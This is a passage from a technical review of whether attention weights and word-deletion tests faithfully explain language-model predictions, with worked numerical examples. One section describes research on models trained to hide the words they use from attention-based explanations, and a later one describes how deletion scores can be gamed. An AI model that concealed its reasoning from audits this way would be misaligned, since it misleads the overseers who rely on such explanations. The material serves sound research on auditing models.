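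Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and any ranking orders them mostly by noise, which could lower τ. Jain and Wallace concede this, but point out that noise should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out measures. Those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out, by more than 0.2 on average, with one dataset as the exception. Jain and Wallace also say that neither measure gives the true importance of each word, and that attention might still agree with them on the few most important words.

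For the second test, they shuffled the weights of each text 100 times without changing the hidden states and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had started with a large weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). In one negative film review, the original weights highlight "waste". The weights found by the search highlight "was" instead, yet the model's output was still 0.01, which is clearly negative.

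The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the difference here. It is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. Many texts came close to this maximum. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words probably reveal the diagnosis in those notes, and moving attention off those words changed the prediction.

Attention weights can matter this little when the hidden states they average all support the same label about equally. Suppose a BiLSTM has read "The film was not good" and spread the negative meaning over all five hidden states, so that each of them alone would give the label "negative" a score between 1.96 and 2.04. Any weighted average of the five also lies in that range, so the probability of "negative" stays between 87.7% and 88.5% whatever the weights are. The model still depends on the word "not", because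 that word affected all five hidden states.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention ranks the hidden states that enter the attention layer by their importance to the decision, a weaker requirement than identifying the important words. Their models sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models had one attention layer over all the words, while others had one over the words of each sentence and a second over the sentences. For models with two layers, Serrano and Smith tested the second.

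They set chosen weights to zero and scaled up the rest to sum to 1 again. For example, setting the first weight to zero changes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during the classifier's training.

Removing the highest weight almost always changed the output more than removing a random one, so the weights aren't meaningless. But the difference was often tiny, even when the highest weight was 0.4 above the random one. In the recurrent models with two attention layers, neither removal changed the decision in 84% to 90% of test texts, even though the final layer in these models usually attends to ten sentences or fewer.

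Redundancy may be part of the reason. A question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, and any one of them is enough. Serrano and Smith therefore also removed attention weights from largest to smallest until the decision changed. If attention ranks hidden states well, removing only a few should change it. They compared this order with a random one, with ranking by gradient (how strongly the decision responds to each weight), and with ranking by gradient times weight.

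Removing weights in order of attention usually changed the decision in fewer steps than removing them at random, but often took more steps than following the gradient order. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder (the part that mixes information between words before attention), the gradient order needed fewer removals in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In recurrent models with attention over hundreds of words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the weights had been removed, so the few brightly coloured words were not necessary for it.

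Decisions changed much sooner in models whose encoder mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side, and sooner still in models without an encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as the gradient or better, though gradient times weight was often better than both. This fits Jain and Wallace's result for their averaging model.

### The objection that weights aren't free to vary

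Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to the swapped weights. A trained attention layer computes its weights from the hidden states, and learns to do so along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed this computation and chose new weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights to keep a single output number unchanged, and its success is not very surprising. The existence of a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

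The objection is stronger against the search than against the shuffling, because finding one odd set of weights among infinitely many proves little. But if randomly shuffling the weights barely changes the output for a text, then that output depends very little on the weights, even if the model would never have produced the shuffled ones.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, which they ran on BiLSTM classifiers. The simplest is to train the model with equal attention weights on all words and see whether it performs worse. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia. It fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, which they dropped because attention weights shouldn't be used to explain a model that doesn't need them. They kept the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of short film reviews, as a borderline case, although the score there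 also fell by only 0.009.

A second test was to train the same model from eight random starts, to see how much the attention weights vary from the random start alone. On SST they were quite stable. For notes classified as not showing diabetes, they varied a great deal, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

In the third test, the researchers gave the weights to another model, which processes each word without context and averages the results using those weights. The table gives F1 scores.

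| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights help a model that was not given its hidden states, so they must carry information about which words are useful for the task. In the terms of the first section, this is good evidence for an information claim but weaker evidence for a reliance claim, because the weights can point to useful words even if the BiLSTM has spread those words' meaning across the hidden states for the whole text and would perform equally well with other weights.

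The adversarial BiLSTM in the last row comes from the fourth test, which addresses the objection to choosing weights separately for each text. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a new model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On all four remaining datasets, they found models with a divergence of at least 0.4 and about the same F1 as the original. On IMDB, a stronger setting produced a divergence of 0.615, not far from the maximum of 0.69, and the model still had an F1 of 0.905. Jain and Wallace's search had exaggerated how freely the weights can vary, but they can still vary a lot under the stricter rules.

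The simple model mostly performed poorly with the adversary's weights, and on IMDB it did much worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this to mean that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about the words. The diabetes figure is weaker evidence, since the adversary's F1 on its own task had already dropped to 0.690 at that setting.

It is also debatable what an adversary of this kind can show about the original model. The adversary has different parameters and may reach the same predictions in a different way, in which case each attention pattern could accurately show what its own model relies on. An adversary is evidence against attention as an explanation only if its attention weights don't match what the adversary itself relies on.

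### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built models with that mismatch in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They chose tasks where certain words are known to matter, such as the pronouns in a biography when the task is to identify the person's gender. They trained models to do these tasks while giving those words almost no attention.

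BERT identified gender correctly 99.9% of the time after this training, though the average attention on the pronouns had fallen from 81% to almost nothing. Without the pronouns in the text, its accuracy was only 73%, so it must still have been using them. Results were similar on most other tasks, but two smaller models lost much of their accuracy when judging film reviews with an irrelevant sentence added.

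The models worked around the restriction in different ways. A BiLSTM can move information about a pronoun into the hidden states of neighbouring words before attention begins. When Pruthi and colleagues set the pronouns' weights to zero in the trained BiLSTM, it was still over 99% accurate. The model without an encoder couldn't do this, so it learned much longer vectors for the pronouns instead. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 adds as much to the average as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

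Three graduate students then looked at highlighted biographies from a model that predicts, partly from gender, whether someone is a physician or a surgeon. With ordinary attention, they thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated attention, they thought it had influenced none, but they still rated the highlighting 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for ordinary attention. The sample was very small, though the three students agreed almost perfectly.

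Someone trained these models to mislead, and most models have had no such training. The study matters most for audits, where the party under inspection may also have trained the model. But attention can also mislead by accident. Pandey and Vashisht (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, studied tasks where the right answer depends on only one part of the input, so it is clear where attention should go. They found that ordinary training can produce accurate models whose attention doesn't identify that part. Training methods that encourage attention to concentrate on few parts helped.

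### Two meanings of "explanation"

Some of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. For Jain and Wallace, an explanation identifies the inputs responsible for the output. By that standard, if several very different sets of weights would give the same output, no single set is an explanation. Serrano and Smith use a similar but narrower standard, that the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance.

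Wiegreffe and Pinter say that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants, faithful or plausible. A plausible explanation needn't be the only one, so Jain and Wallace's swapped weights don't count against it, and the right test would be to ask people. For faithful explanations, Wiegreffe and Pinter find it reasonable to require uniqueness, and they say their own adversarial models should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true explanation. The two papers agree more about what a model relies on than their titles suggest.

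*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the goal in all three of the 2019 papers on attention as an explanation was to find the input words most important to a prediction. Other methods, such as those based on gradients or on deleting words, were designed for that purpose, so the paper questions why researchers would use attention for it at all.

### Weight, contribution and effect

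*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, a 2024 paper by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, makes a mathematical comparison of attention with other attributions. A model with one attention layer and no encoder is simple enough to compare them by hand. Let *s*ₜ be the score that word *t* would produce if it had all the attention. The model's score is then *f* = Σ αₜ*s*ₜ, and each word contributes αₜ*s*ₜ to it. If we remove the word and rescale the other weights, the score falls by

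αₜ(*s*ₜ − *f*) / (1 − αₜ).

The weight αₜ appears in all of these quantities, but the other two also depend on *s*ₜ, which no attention picture shows. In this invented example, *f* is the score for "negative", and the model predicts "negative" when *f* is above 0.

| Word | Weight αₜ | *s*ₜ | Contribution | Fall in *f* if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| film | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
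| was | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |
| not | 0.30 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.71 |
| good | 0.50 | −1 | −0.5 | −2.00 |

The score is 1.0, so the model predicts "negative". Half of the attention is on "good", which lowers the score. Removing "good" would raise the score to 3.0 and make the prediction more certain, while removing "not" would lower it to −0.71 and change the label. A reader of the attention picture would wrongly take "good" as the reason for the decision.

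A word can also have a large attention weight and no effect. If *s*ₜ equals *f*, removing the word changes nothing. In a BiLSTM that has spread the meaning over the whole text, every *s*ₜ is close to *f*, so removing any one word changes little.

### What changes in a transformer

The models debated in 2019 produced one weight per word, but a transformer produces many. BERT's base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For "The film was not good" with two special tokens added, each head computes 7 × 7 = 49 weights, which makes 7,056 in total. Anyone who draws a single picture has to choose some of these or average them. Averaging can hide a strong link found by only one head. If one head gives the link from "good" to "not" a weight of 0.9 and the other eleven in its layer give it 0.02, the average is 0.093, which is lower than the average for a link with a weight of 0.1 in every head.

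The length of the vectors matters here too. An attention head adds up terms of the form α*f*(*x*), where α is the attention weight on token *x* and *f*(*x*) is now the vector the head makes from *x* using its value and output matrices. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured the length of each term instead of just α. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.5, and another a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 5, the terms have lengths 0.4 and 1.0, so the token with less attention contributes more.

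Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found surprisingly high attention weights on full stops, commas and special tokens, above all on the separator [SEP]. They found that these tokens contribute little, because their vectors are short where their weights are high. For [SEP], the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. This supports an earlier suggestion that a head attends to [SEP] when it has no useful information to add, much as heads in newer models use attention sinks.

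Common words also had shorter vectors. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT thus reduces the influence of words such as "the" in a way that the weights don't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure on a German–English translation model, where attention should show which German word each English word comes from. In the best layer, the error rate against human annotations was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths, averaged over five training runs. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 60.4%, so an analyst who picked a layer at random would do badly with either.

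This test measures agreement with human annotators about translation, not how much the output depends on each word. Lengths also leave out direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel, as the contributions of matching brackets must in the models Wen and colleagues analysed. A head's output is also only an intermediate result, which later layers may not use.

### For or against the prediction

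An attention weight is never negative, so it can't show whether a word supports or opposes a prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. For each input, they removed the token with the largest weight. If the model became more confident in its prediction, the token had opposed that prediction, and they counted a violation. They averaged the results over three ways of removing tokens.

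Besides plain attention, they tested attention multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative. To find out what the gradient adds, they also multiplied attention by only the gradient's sign and by only its size. The table shows the share of violations on Yelp reviews, news topics and questions about images.

| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
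| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

A token that raised or lowered confidence at random would fail about half the time, so 40% is not far from guessing. Liu and colleagues conclude that a good explanation must identify the direction of an effect. Their figures suggest that direction is only part of the problem. Like plain attention, weight times the size of the gradient is never negative, yet it does slightly better than the signed version, and much better on news. Plain attention evidently also quite often picks the wrong token, one with too little influence for its direction to be reliable.

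The usual measures of faithfulness barely detected these failures. On two of the image models, plain attention had a violation rate of about 40%, yet it scored about as well as attention times gradient, or better, on two of the standard measures. Those measures remove many tokens at once, so one token with the wrong sign hardly affects them. Violations also became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to the text models, which is a concern for large transformers. Their test has limits, because a text with a word missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

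### Attention in recent models

Researchers still look at attention in current language models, though usually more cautiously than before. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention pictures as correlational. The pictures can suggest hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by ablation or similar methods.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example close to the "not good" problem. It studies language models that are told not to use a certain word and sometimes use it anyway. In the cases where most failures occur, the average attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both failures and successes, and the attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 and 0.012. A picture of average attention would therefore look the same whether or not the model obeyed. These averages are taken over heads, so they could hide a difference in one or two heads.

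The results can be more favourable to attention when researchers check it against interventions. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues looked for the sentences that matter most in a language model's written reasoning. They had the model continue many times from a given sentence and from alternatives with a different meaning, and compared the final answers. They also looked for attention heads through which many later sentences attend to the same few earlier ones. Both methods pointed to sentences that make a plan or go back on an earlier step. Because the resampling tests what the final answer relies on, this agreement supports using the attention patterns as a sign of reliance. Agreement about kinds of sentences is weaker evidence than agreement about each sentence, but the early attention pictures lacked evidence of this sort.

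Evidence from biology is more discouraging. scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on gene activity in single cells, with genes in place of words. Biologists hope that attention between two genes shows that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026) examined this in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability*, using 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests.

The attention patterns had biological structure, with early layers reflecting which proteins interact and late layers reflecting which genes regulate others. Kendiukhov then tested whether attention helps predict what happens in a cell when an experimenter disturbs a gene. The score was AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen real effect above a randomly chosen non-effect, so 0.5 is guessing. Attention between genes scored 0.70, as did simple correlations in gene activity. Trivial baselines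 that use genes individually scored 0.81 to 0.88, and adding scores for pairs of genes didn't improve the prediction.

These figures show that attention is a poor guide to how cells respond, but they don't measure how well it reflects what the model relies on. A model could rely heavily on a link between two genes that doesn't exist in any cell, and attention would then describe the model accurately but the biology wrongly. Attention could also match real biology perfectly in a head whose output the model never uses.

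Another of Kendiukhov's experiments tested reliance more directly by ablating the heads that seemed to carry regulatory information. Performance didn't drop, so the model didn't need those heads for the task, although other heads may have compensated for their loss. Someone who had seen only the biological structure would probably have expected a drop.

### Clustering the weights

An analyst can also build token groups from attention weights instead of hidden states, by joining either tokens that attend strongly to each other or tokens that distribute their attention in similar ways. Both methods use only the weights, so they have the problems described above. In the one-layer example, changing *s*ₜ for "not" from 5 to 0 would change the label from "negative" to "positive" without changing any weight or group. Conversely, Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights would give different groups for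 nearly the same output.

Clustering attention weights can also group words that receive different information. Suppose "film" puts 0.9 of its attention on [SEP] and 0.1 on "The", while "good" puts 0.9 on [SEP] and 0.1 on "not". The cosine similarity of these two sets of weights is 0.81/0.82 = 0.99, so the two words are grouped together. But if the vector for [SEP] is close to zero, as Kobayashi and colleagues' results suggest it may be, almost everything "film" receives comes from "The", and almost everything "good" receives comes from "not". Clustering the terms α*f*(*x*) instead of the weights would keep the words apart if the vectors for "The" and "not" point in different directions.

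Attention is also directional, but most clustering methods need a symmetric similarity measure. If the attention weight from "good" to "not" is 0.6 and the weight from "not" to "good" is 0.1, the analyst will typically average them to 0.35, so the picture no longer shows which word attends more to the other.

Some of the tests from the dispute also work for groups with little change. Retraining a model from several random starts, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, would show which groups come back each time. Their equal-weights test suits HyperABSA, which uses attention to combine the words inside each group. If the system did just as well with equal weights, the attention within groups would explain very little. Pruthi and colleagues found that a word that receives almost no attention can still decide the output, which is a reason to test the words outside a group too.

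## Deleting groups of words from the input

A word with a high attention weight may have little effect on the answer. A more direct test of whether a model relies on certain words is to delete them, run the model again and see whether the output changes. This works with any model, even one whose hidden states the analyst can't see. But researchers designed most deletion tests for explanations that score single words, and testing a group requires extra controls.

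### Scoring a group by deletion

Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives its original label for the text *x*, and let *G* be a group of words in it. The two standard scores are

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *G*)

sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*G* alone).

The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) traces comprehensiveness and sufficiency to Yu and colleagues (2019) and DeYoung and colleagues (2020). A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the words it selects weakens the prediction. With this formula, it also has low sufficiency, because those words alone preserve the prediction. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better for both.

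Suppose a classifier reads the review "A superb cast and wonderful music" and gives "positive" a probability of 0.95. The probability falls to 0.40 when "superb" and "wonderful" are deleted, and to 0.90 when only those two words are kept. The pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.05, both good scores.

An explanation that ranks words has no fixed group to delete. Analysts therefore delete the top word, then the top two, and so on up to some number *K*, and average the drops:

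(1/*K*) Σₖ [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k* words)], for *k* from 1 to *K*.

The area over the deletion curve (often called AOPC, for "area over the perturbation curve") is the space between the original score and the falling curve. The same formula works for an explanation made of groups if each step deletes a whole group. Large groups then have an unfair advantage, so the analyst should compare explanations at equal numbers of deleted words.

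There are several ways to delete a word from the input. Cutting it out moves the later words forward, while replacing it with a mask token keeps every position but leaves a gap in the sentence. Zeroing the word's input vector gives the model something that corresponds to no word. The choice of method can change the result. For example, cutting "not" from "The film was not good" leaves an ordinary sentence with the opposite meaning, while masking it leaves the meaning open.

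### Why the words have to go together

In the example, the classifier needs only one of the two adjectives.

| Adjectives left in the review | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| "superb" and "wonderful" | 0.95 |
| "superb" only | 0.93 |
| "wonderful" only | 0.93 |
| neither | 0.40 |

Deleting either adjective lowers the model's output by 0.02, but deleting both lowers it by 0.55. Deleting one word at a time would therefore make both seem nearly irrelevant. The area over the deletion curve also misses their joint effect at its first step, which deletes only one word. If deleting "cast" has no effect, the area is (0.02 + 0.55 + 0.55)/3 = 0.37 for the order "superb, wonderful, cast" but only 0.20 for "superb, cast, wonderful".

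The interaction of two words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for:

*f*(both) − *f*(first) − *f*(second) + *f*(neither),

where *f*(first) is the score with only the first of the two words left in. In this case it is 0.95 − 0.93 − 0.93 + 0.40 = −0.51. The same number comes from adding the two separate drops and subtracting the joint one, 0.04 − 0.55. A negative value means that the words can stand in for each other.

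Negation produces an interaction of the opposite sign. Suppose a model gives "The film was not good" a probability of 0.90 for "negative". The probability falls to 0.05 without "not", to 0.60 without "good", and to 0.50 without either. The interaction is 0.90 − 0.60 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.75. The joint drop from deleting both words is only 0.40, less than half the 0.85 drop from deleting "not" alone. An analyst who judged groups by their joint drop would conclude that "not" is a better explanation than "not good", although the model clearly combines the two words.

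The size of an interaction also depends on the scale of the output. A two-class readout turns a raw score *z* into the probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Suppose a model starts from a raw score of 0 and adds 3 for each positive word. The probability is 0.50 with neither of two such words, 0.95 with one, and 0.998 with both. The interaction in raw scores is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0, but in probabilities it is −0.41, which looks like redundancy. It is negative because the probability levels off as it approaches 1.

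In the film example, the two adjectives are still redundant when measured in raw scores. The first adds about 2.99 and the second only 0.36, so the interaction is −2.63. Analysts should compute interactions on both scales before drawing conclusions from a negative one.

The full calculation runs the model once for every subset of the group, so *n* words need 2ⁿ runs and eight words need 256. Comparing the joint drop with the sum of the separate drops takes only ten runs for a group of eight. This comparison gives the total departure from simple addition but does not show which of the eight words interact.

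### Testing the grouping as well as the words

Deleting almost any two words from a short review causes some drop, so a joint drop means little without a comparison. The analyst also deletes many random groups, matched in word type, and records how often the drop is at least as large as the one for the group in the picture. If the pictured group contains "superb" and "wonderful" and the random groups mostly contain "a" and "and", the test shows little more than that adjectives matter in reviews.

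A large drop in score when a group is deleted shows that its words matter, but not that the model relies on their grouping. Suppose deleting either of two adjectives lowers the score by 0.20, and deleting both lowers it by 0.40. The pair will beat most random pairs on this test, even though its effect is just the sum of the two separate effects. Any group that contains one decisive word will also do well.

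In a second comparison, the analyst divides all the words in the picture into new groups of the same sizes, deletes one group at a time and adds up the drops. The table shows this comparison for the four content words of the review, assuming that "cast" and "music" have no effect.

| Groups | First drop | Second drop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "superb", "wonderful" / "cast", "music" | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
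| "superb", "cast" / "wonderful", "music" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "superb", "music" / "wonderful", "cast" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If each word contributed a fixed amount, the three totals would be equal, because every grouping deletes every word exactly once. Any difference between the totals must come from interactions between words.

Negation reverses the sign of the difference. If "film" and "was" have no effect, the groups "not good" and "film was" give a total of 0.40, while separating "not" from "good" gives 0.85 + 0.30 = 1.15. A picture with both kinds of group could produce an average total because the two effects cancel, so it is safer to compare the size of each group's interaction, ignoring the sign, with the sizes in the regrouped versions.

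Random regrouping also separates words that were next to each other. Neighbouring words probably interact more than distant ones in most models, because phrases are made of neighbours. A fair test should therefore also use consecutive chunks of the sentence as groups. If the chunks do as well as the clusters, the picture adds nothing about the model's behaviour that the word order didn't already suggest.

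If a group passes all these tests, the output depends on its words in combination. But the picture groups words whose hidden states are similar, and deletion doesn't test whether the model uses that similarity. Deleting a word also changes the hidden states at the other positions, and clustering the shortened text might produce quite different groups. Kashyap and colleagues' comparison with random clusters doesn't settle the question either, because they trained a separate model for each way of grouping.

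### Single words, pairs and spans compared

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, ran deletion tests on explanations made of single words, pairs of words and groups of longer spans. This Sun also wrote the thesis above, and is not the Sun who studied massive activations. They tested BERT and BART, an encoder-decoder transformer, on SNLI and FEVER. In SNLI the model decides whether a premise supports a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, and in FEVER it makes the same decision about evidence and a claim. The fine-tuned models reached F1 scores between 85% and 89%.

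Every input thus has two parts, and each pair joins a word in one part to a word in the other. Three techniques supplied the importance scores:

- Shapley values average the effect of removing a word over many subsets of the remaining words. For a pair, the method considers only subsets that contain the other word of the pair.
- Attention takes weights from the most important head in the last layer. A single word's score is the weight between it and the first token, and a pair's score is the average weight between its two words.
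- Integrated gradients add up how strongly the output responds to a word as its input vector grows from a neutral starting point to its real value. For pairs, a related method does this for attention links.

Sun and colleagues made the span groups by treating the words as points in a network and the pair scores as the strengths of the links between them. They then used Louvain community detection, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, to find sets of words with strong links within each set and weak links between sets. Neighbouring words in the same set became spans. Unlike the groups in a dendrogram, which come from the similarity of hidden states, these groups come from estimates of joint importance. If they do badly on deletion tests, there is little reason to expect similarity groups to do better, though being sure would require running the test.

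The text describes the score used to rank span groups as the average of each group's pair scores, but the formula divides their sum by the number of words in the group. If every pair has the score *s*, a group with one word on each side gets *s*/2 and a group with four on each side gets 16*s*/8 = 2*s*. Taken literally, the formula favours large groups, which would bring in more words that don't matter.

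For the deletion tests, they masked the words in the top three span groups of each text, and the same number of words for the other two types. They counted how often the predicted label changed, whereas the formulas above measure the drop in probability. In the film example, counting label changes gives 0 for deleting either adjective alone and 1 for deleting both. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.51 also counts as 0, while a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as 1.

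Two models, two tasks and three techniques give 12 comparisons between the explanation types. The table shows how many each type won and how it compared with random selections of the same type.

| | Most comprehensive | Against random | Most sufficient | Against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 7 of 12 | always better | 3 of 12 | consistently better |
| Word pairs | 5 of 12 | mostly worse with integrated gradients | 2 of 12 | struggled on FEVER |
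| Span groups | 0 of 12 | always better | 7 of 12 | struggled on FEVER |

Span groups never scored best on comprehensiveness, though they always did better than random spans. Sun and colleagues explain that the method adds context to make a group more coherent, so it often includes words that don't contribute to the prediction. This lowers its score when every method deletes the same number of words. With four deletions, a single-word method can delete the four most important words, while a span such as "a really superb cast" uses three of them on the words around "superb".

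Sun and colleagues credit the same coherence for the spans' better sufficiency, because a phrase means more than scattered words when the rest of the input is masked. But any intact phrase may have this advantage. The chosen spans had trouble outperforming random spans on FEVER, so much of the benefit there could come from keeping any phrases intact. Sun and colleagues suspect that FEVER's longer texts made it harder for the explanations to capture the model's reasoning.

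The random selections were matched slightly less closely than in the comparison described earlier. They contained the average number of words for the whole dataset, so they could be too short for one text and too long for another. The sufficiency score is also described inconsistently. The formula adds a point when the label stays the same, so higher scores should be better, but the figure captions say lower is better. The appendix describes averaging prediction changes, which fits the captions.

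The tests also can't show whether the grouping matters, because they delete the words in the top groups and ignore which words belong together. If the same words were grouped differently, deleting them all would leave the same masked text. Sun acknowledges in the thesis, which reprints the study, that the comparison flattens the interactive explanations and accounts only for the number of words. The results therefore show which method finds influential words, and they favour the methods that don't group words into spans.

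### Groups that people and other models find helpful

Span groups did better on the measures that don't involve deletion. One of these measures was agreement with the words that human annotators marked as important. Sun and colleagues scored this with mean average precision, which is 100 if every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. The table shows their scores averaged over the three techniques, with the score for random selections in brackets.

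| | Span groups | Word pairs | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 76.8 (77.0) | 75.9 (75.0) | 74.6 (76.3) |
| BERT, FEVER | 69.3 (67.5) | 68.2 (65.9) | 58.7 (63.1) |
| BART, SNLI | 79.7 (70.0) | 82.3 (75.3) | 70.0 (73.3) |
| BART, FEVER | 68.1 (69.5) | 67.1 (68.1) | 56.4 (60.9) |

Sun and colleagues conclude that people find spans more plausible than the other types, but the random scores weaken the evidence for this. Across the individual techniques, spans beat random spans in only 7 of 12 cases, and single words beat random words in 2 of 12. On FEVER, even random spans agree with the annotators better than the best single-word method. The annotations help explain this result. FEVER had no marked single words, so the researchers took them from annotated pairs, which favors explanations made of pairs or spans.

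A stricter version of the measure scores an explanation on whether it connects the same words that the annotators connected. With BERT and attention on SNLI, the spans' score fell from 78.3 for words to 57.4 for connections, and on FEVER no method scored above 28.2. Spans beat random spans in 11 of 12 cases on this measure, so the method captures something about which words people put together. A grouping picture is meant to show both the right words and the right groups, but the groups are still much harder to get right.

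Sun and colleagues see a trade-off between comprehensiveness and plausibility. The groups that look best to people are not the ones whose removal most often changes the prediction. This is a reason for caution about dendrograms and hyperedges, because the main evidence for them so far is that they look right.

The other measure was simulatability, meaning how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. Sun and colleagues used a second model of the same design in place of people. They trained it to imitate the first model, once with the explanations marked in the text and once without. This table shows the gain in F1 points from the explanations, again averaged over the techniques.

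| | Span groups | Word pairs | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| BERT, FEVER | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| BART, SNLI | 7.3 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| BART, FEVER | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The paper counts 9 wins out of 12 for spans, though its results show 10. The largest gain, 8.3 points, came from single words chosen by Shapley values. The results also depend on the format. When the researchers added the explanation to the end of the text instead of marking words inside it, spans won all six comparisons for BART but only two of six for BERT.

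These gains are harder to interpret than they look, because the study compares them with no explanation at all and doesn't include random highlights. A technique that explains the predicted label may also choose different words for different labels, and an imitator could learn that pattern without learning anything about the first model's reasoning. (A fourth measure, complexity, records how evenly the importance scores are spread. Spans and single words had similar scores and pairs were generally worse, but this says nothing about reliance.)

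### Deleted text is unlike ordinary text

The most common objection to deletion tests is that models have rarely been trained on text with missing words. If deleting a group of words lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.40, part of the fall may come from the damage to the sentence rather than the loss of those particular words. Hase and colleagues raised this problem in 2021, and in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues call it a major concern that undermines the reliability of such tests.

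Comparing the group with matched random groups partly solves this problem. If masking six random words lowers the model's score by 0.30 and masking the six words of a group lowers it by 0.45, only the extra 0.15 can count as evidence that the model relies on that group. This works as long as both deletions do similar damage to the sentence, which is another reason to match word types. Training the model on masked texts would reduce the problem further, but an analyst explaining an existing model can't change how it was trained.

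Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to retrain the model on data with the supposedly important inputs removed. The new model has been trained on such texts, so their unfamiliarity can't explain a fall in its accuracy. But it is a different model, and the difference matters when the text is redundant. Without "superb" and "wonderful", a retrained classifier might learn to rely on another clue that the original ignored, and its accuracy might hardly fall, even though the original relied on the two adjectives. Retraining tests whether the rest of the text contains enough information for the task (an information claim, in the terms of the first section), not what the original model uses.

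A simpler solution is to replace the words instead of deleting them, which leaves no holes. Replacing "superb" with "recent" gives "A recent cast and wonderful music", which is odd but complete. The result then depends on the substitute, so an analyst should try several and average the results.

### Inflated scores and unequal models

Hsia and colleagues argued in 2024 that deletion scores can be gamed. Suppose a developer adds a rule to the film classifier that returns a probability of 0.50 whenever the input contains a mask token. Ordinary reviews contain no mask tokens, so their predictions stay the same. But masking any word now lowers the score for our review from 0.95 to 0.50, so every explanation, good or bad, gets a comprehensiveness of 0.45.

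Testing random groups reveals this trick, because they also score 0.45. It wouldn't reveal a rule that reacts only when the missing words are ones a particular explanation method tends to choose. The analyst could catch such a rule by repeating the test with words replaced instead of masked.

Even without dishonesty, an explanation method that chooses words by trying out deletions will do well on a deletion test almost by construction. Shapley values work this way, which may have helped them in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, where they and attention generally beat integrated gradients on comprehensiveness. Attention doesn't involve any deletion, so this can't be the whole reason. Searching all possible groups for the one whose deletion causes the largest drop would give the best score, but showing that the group meant anything more would require kinds of deletion not used in the search.

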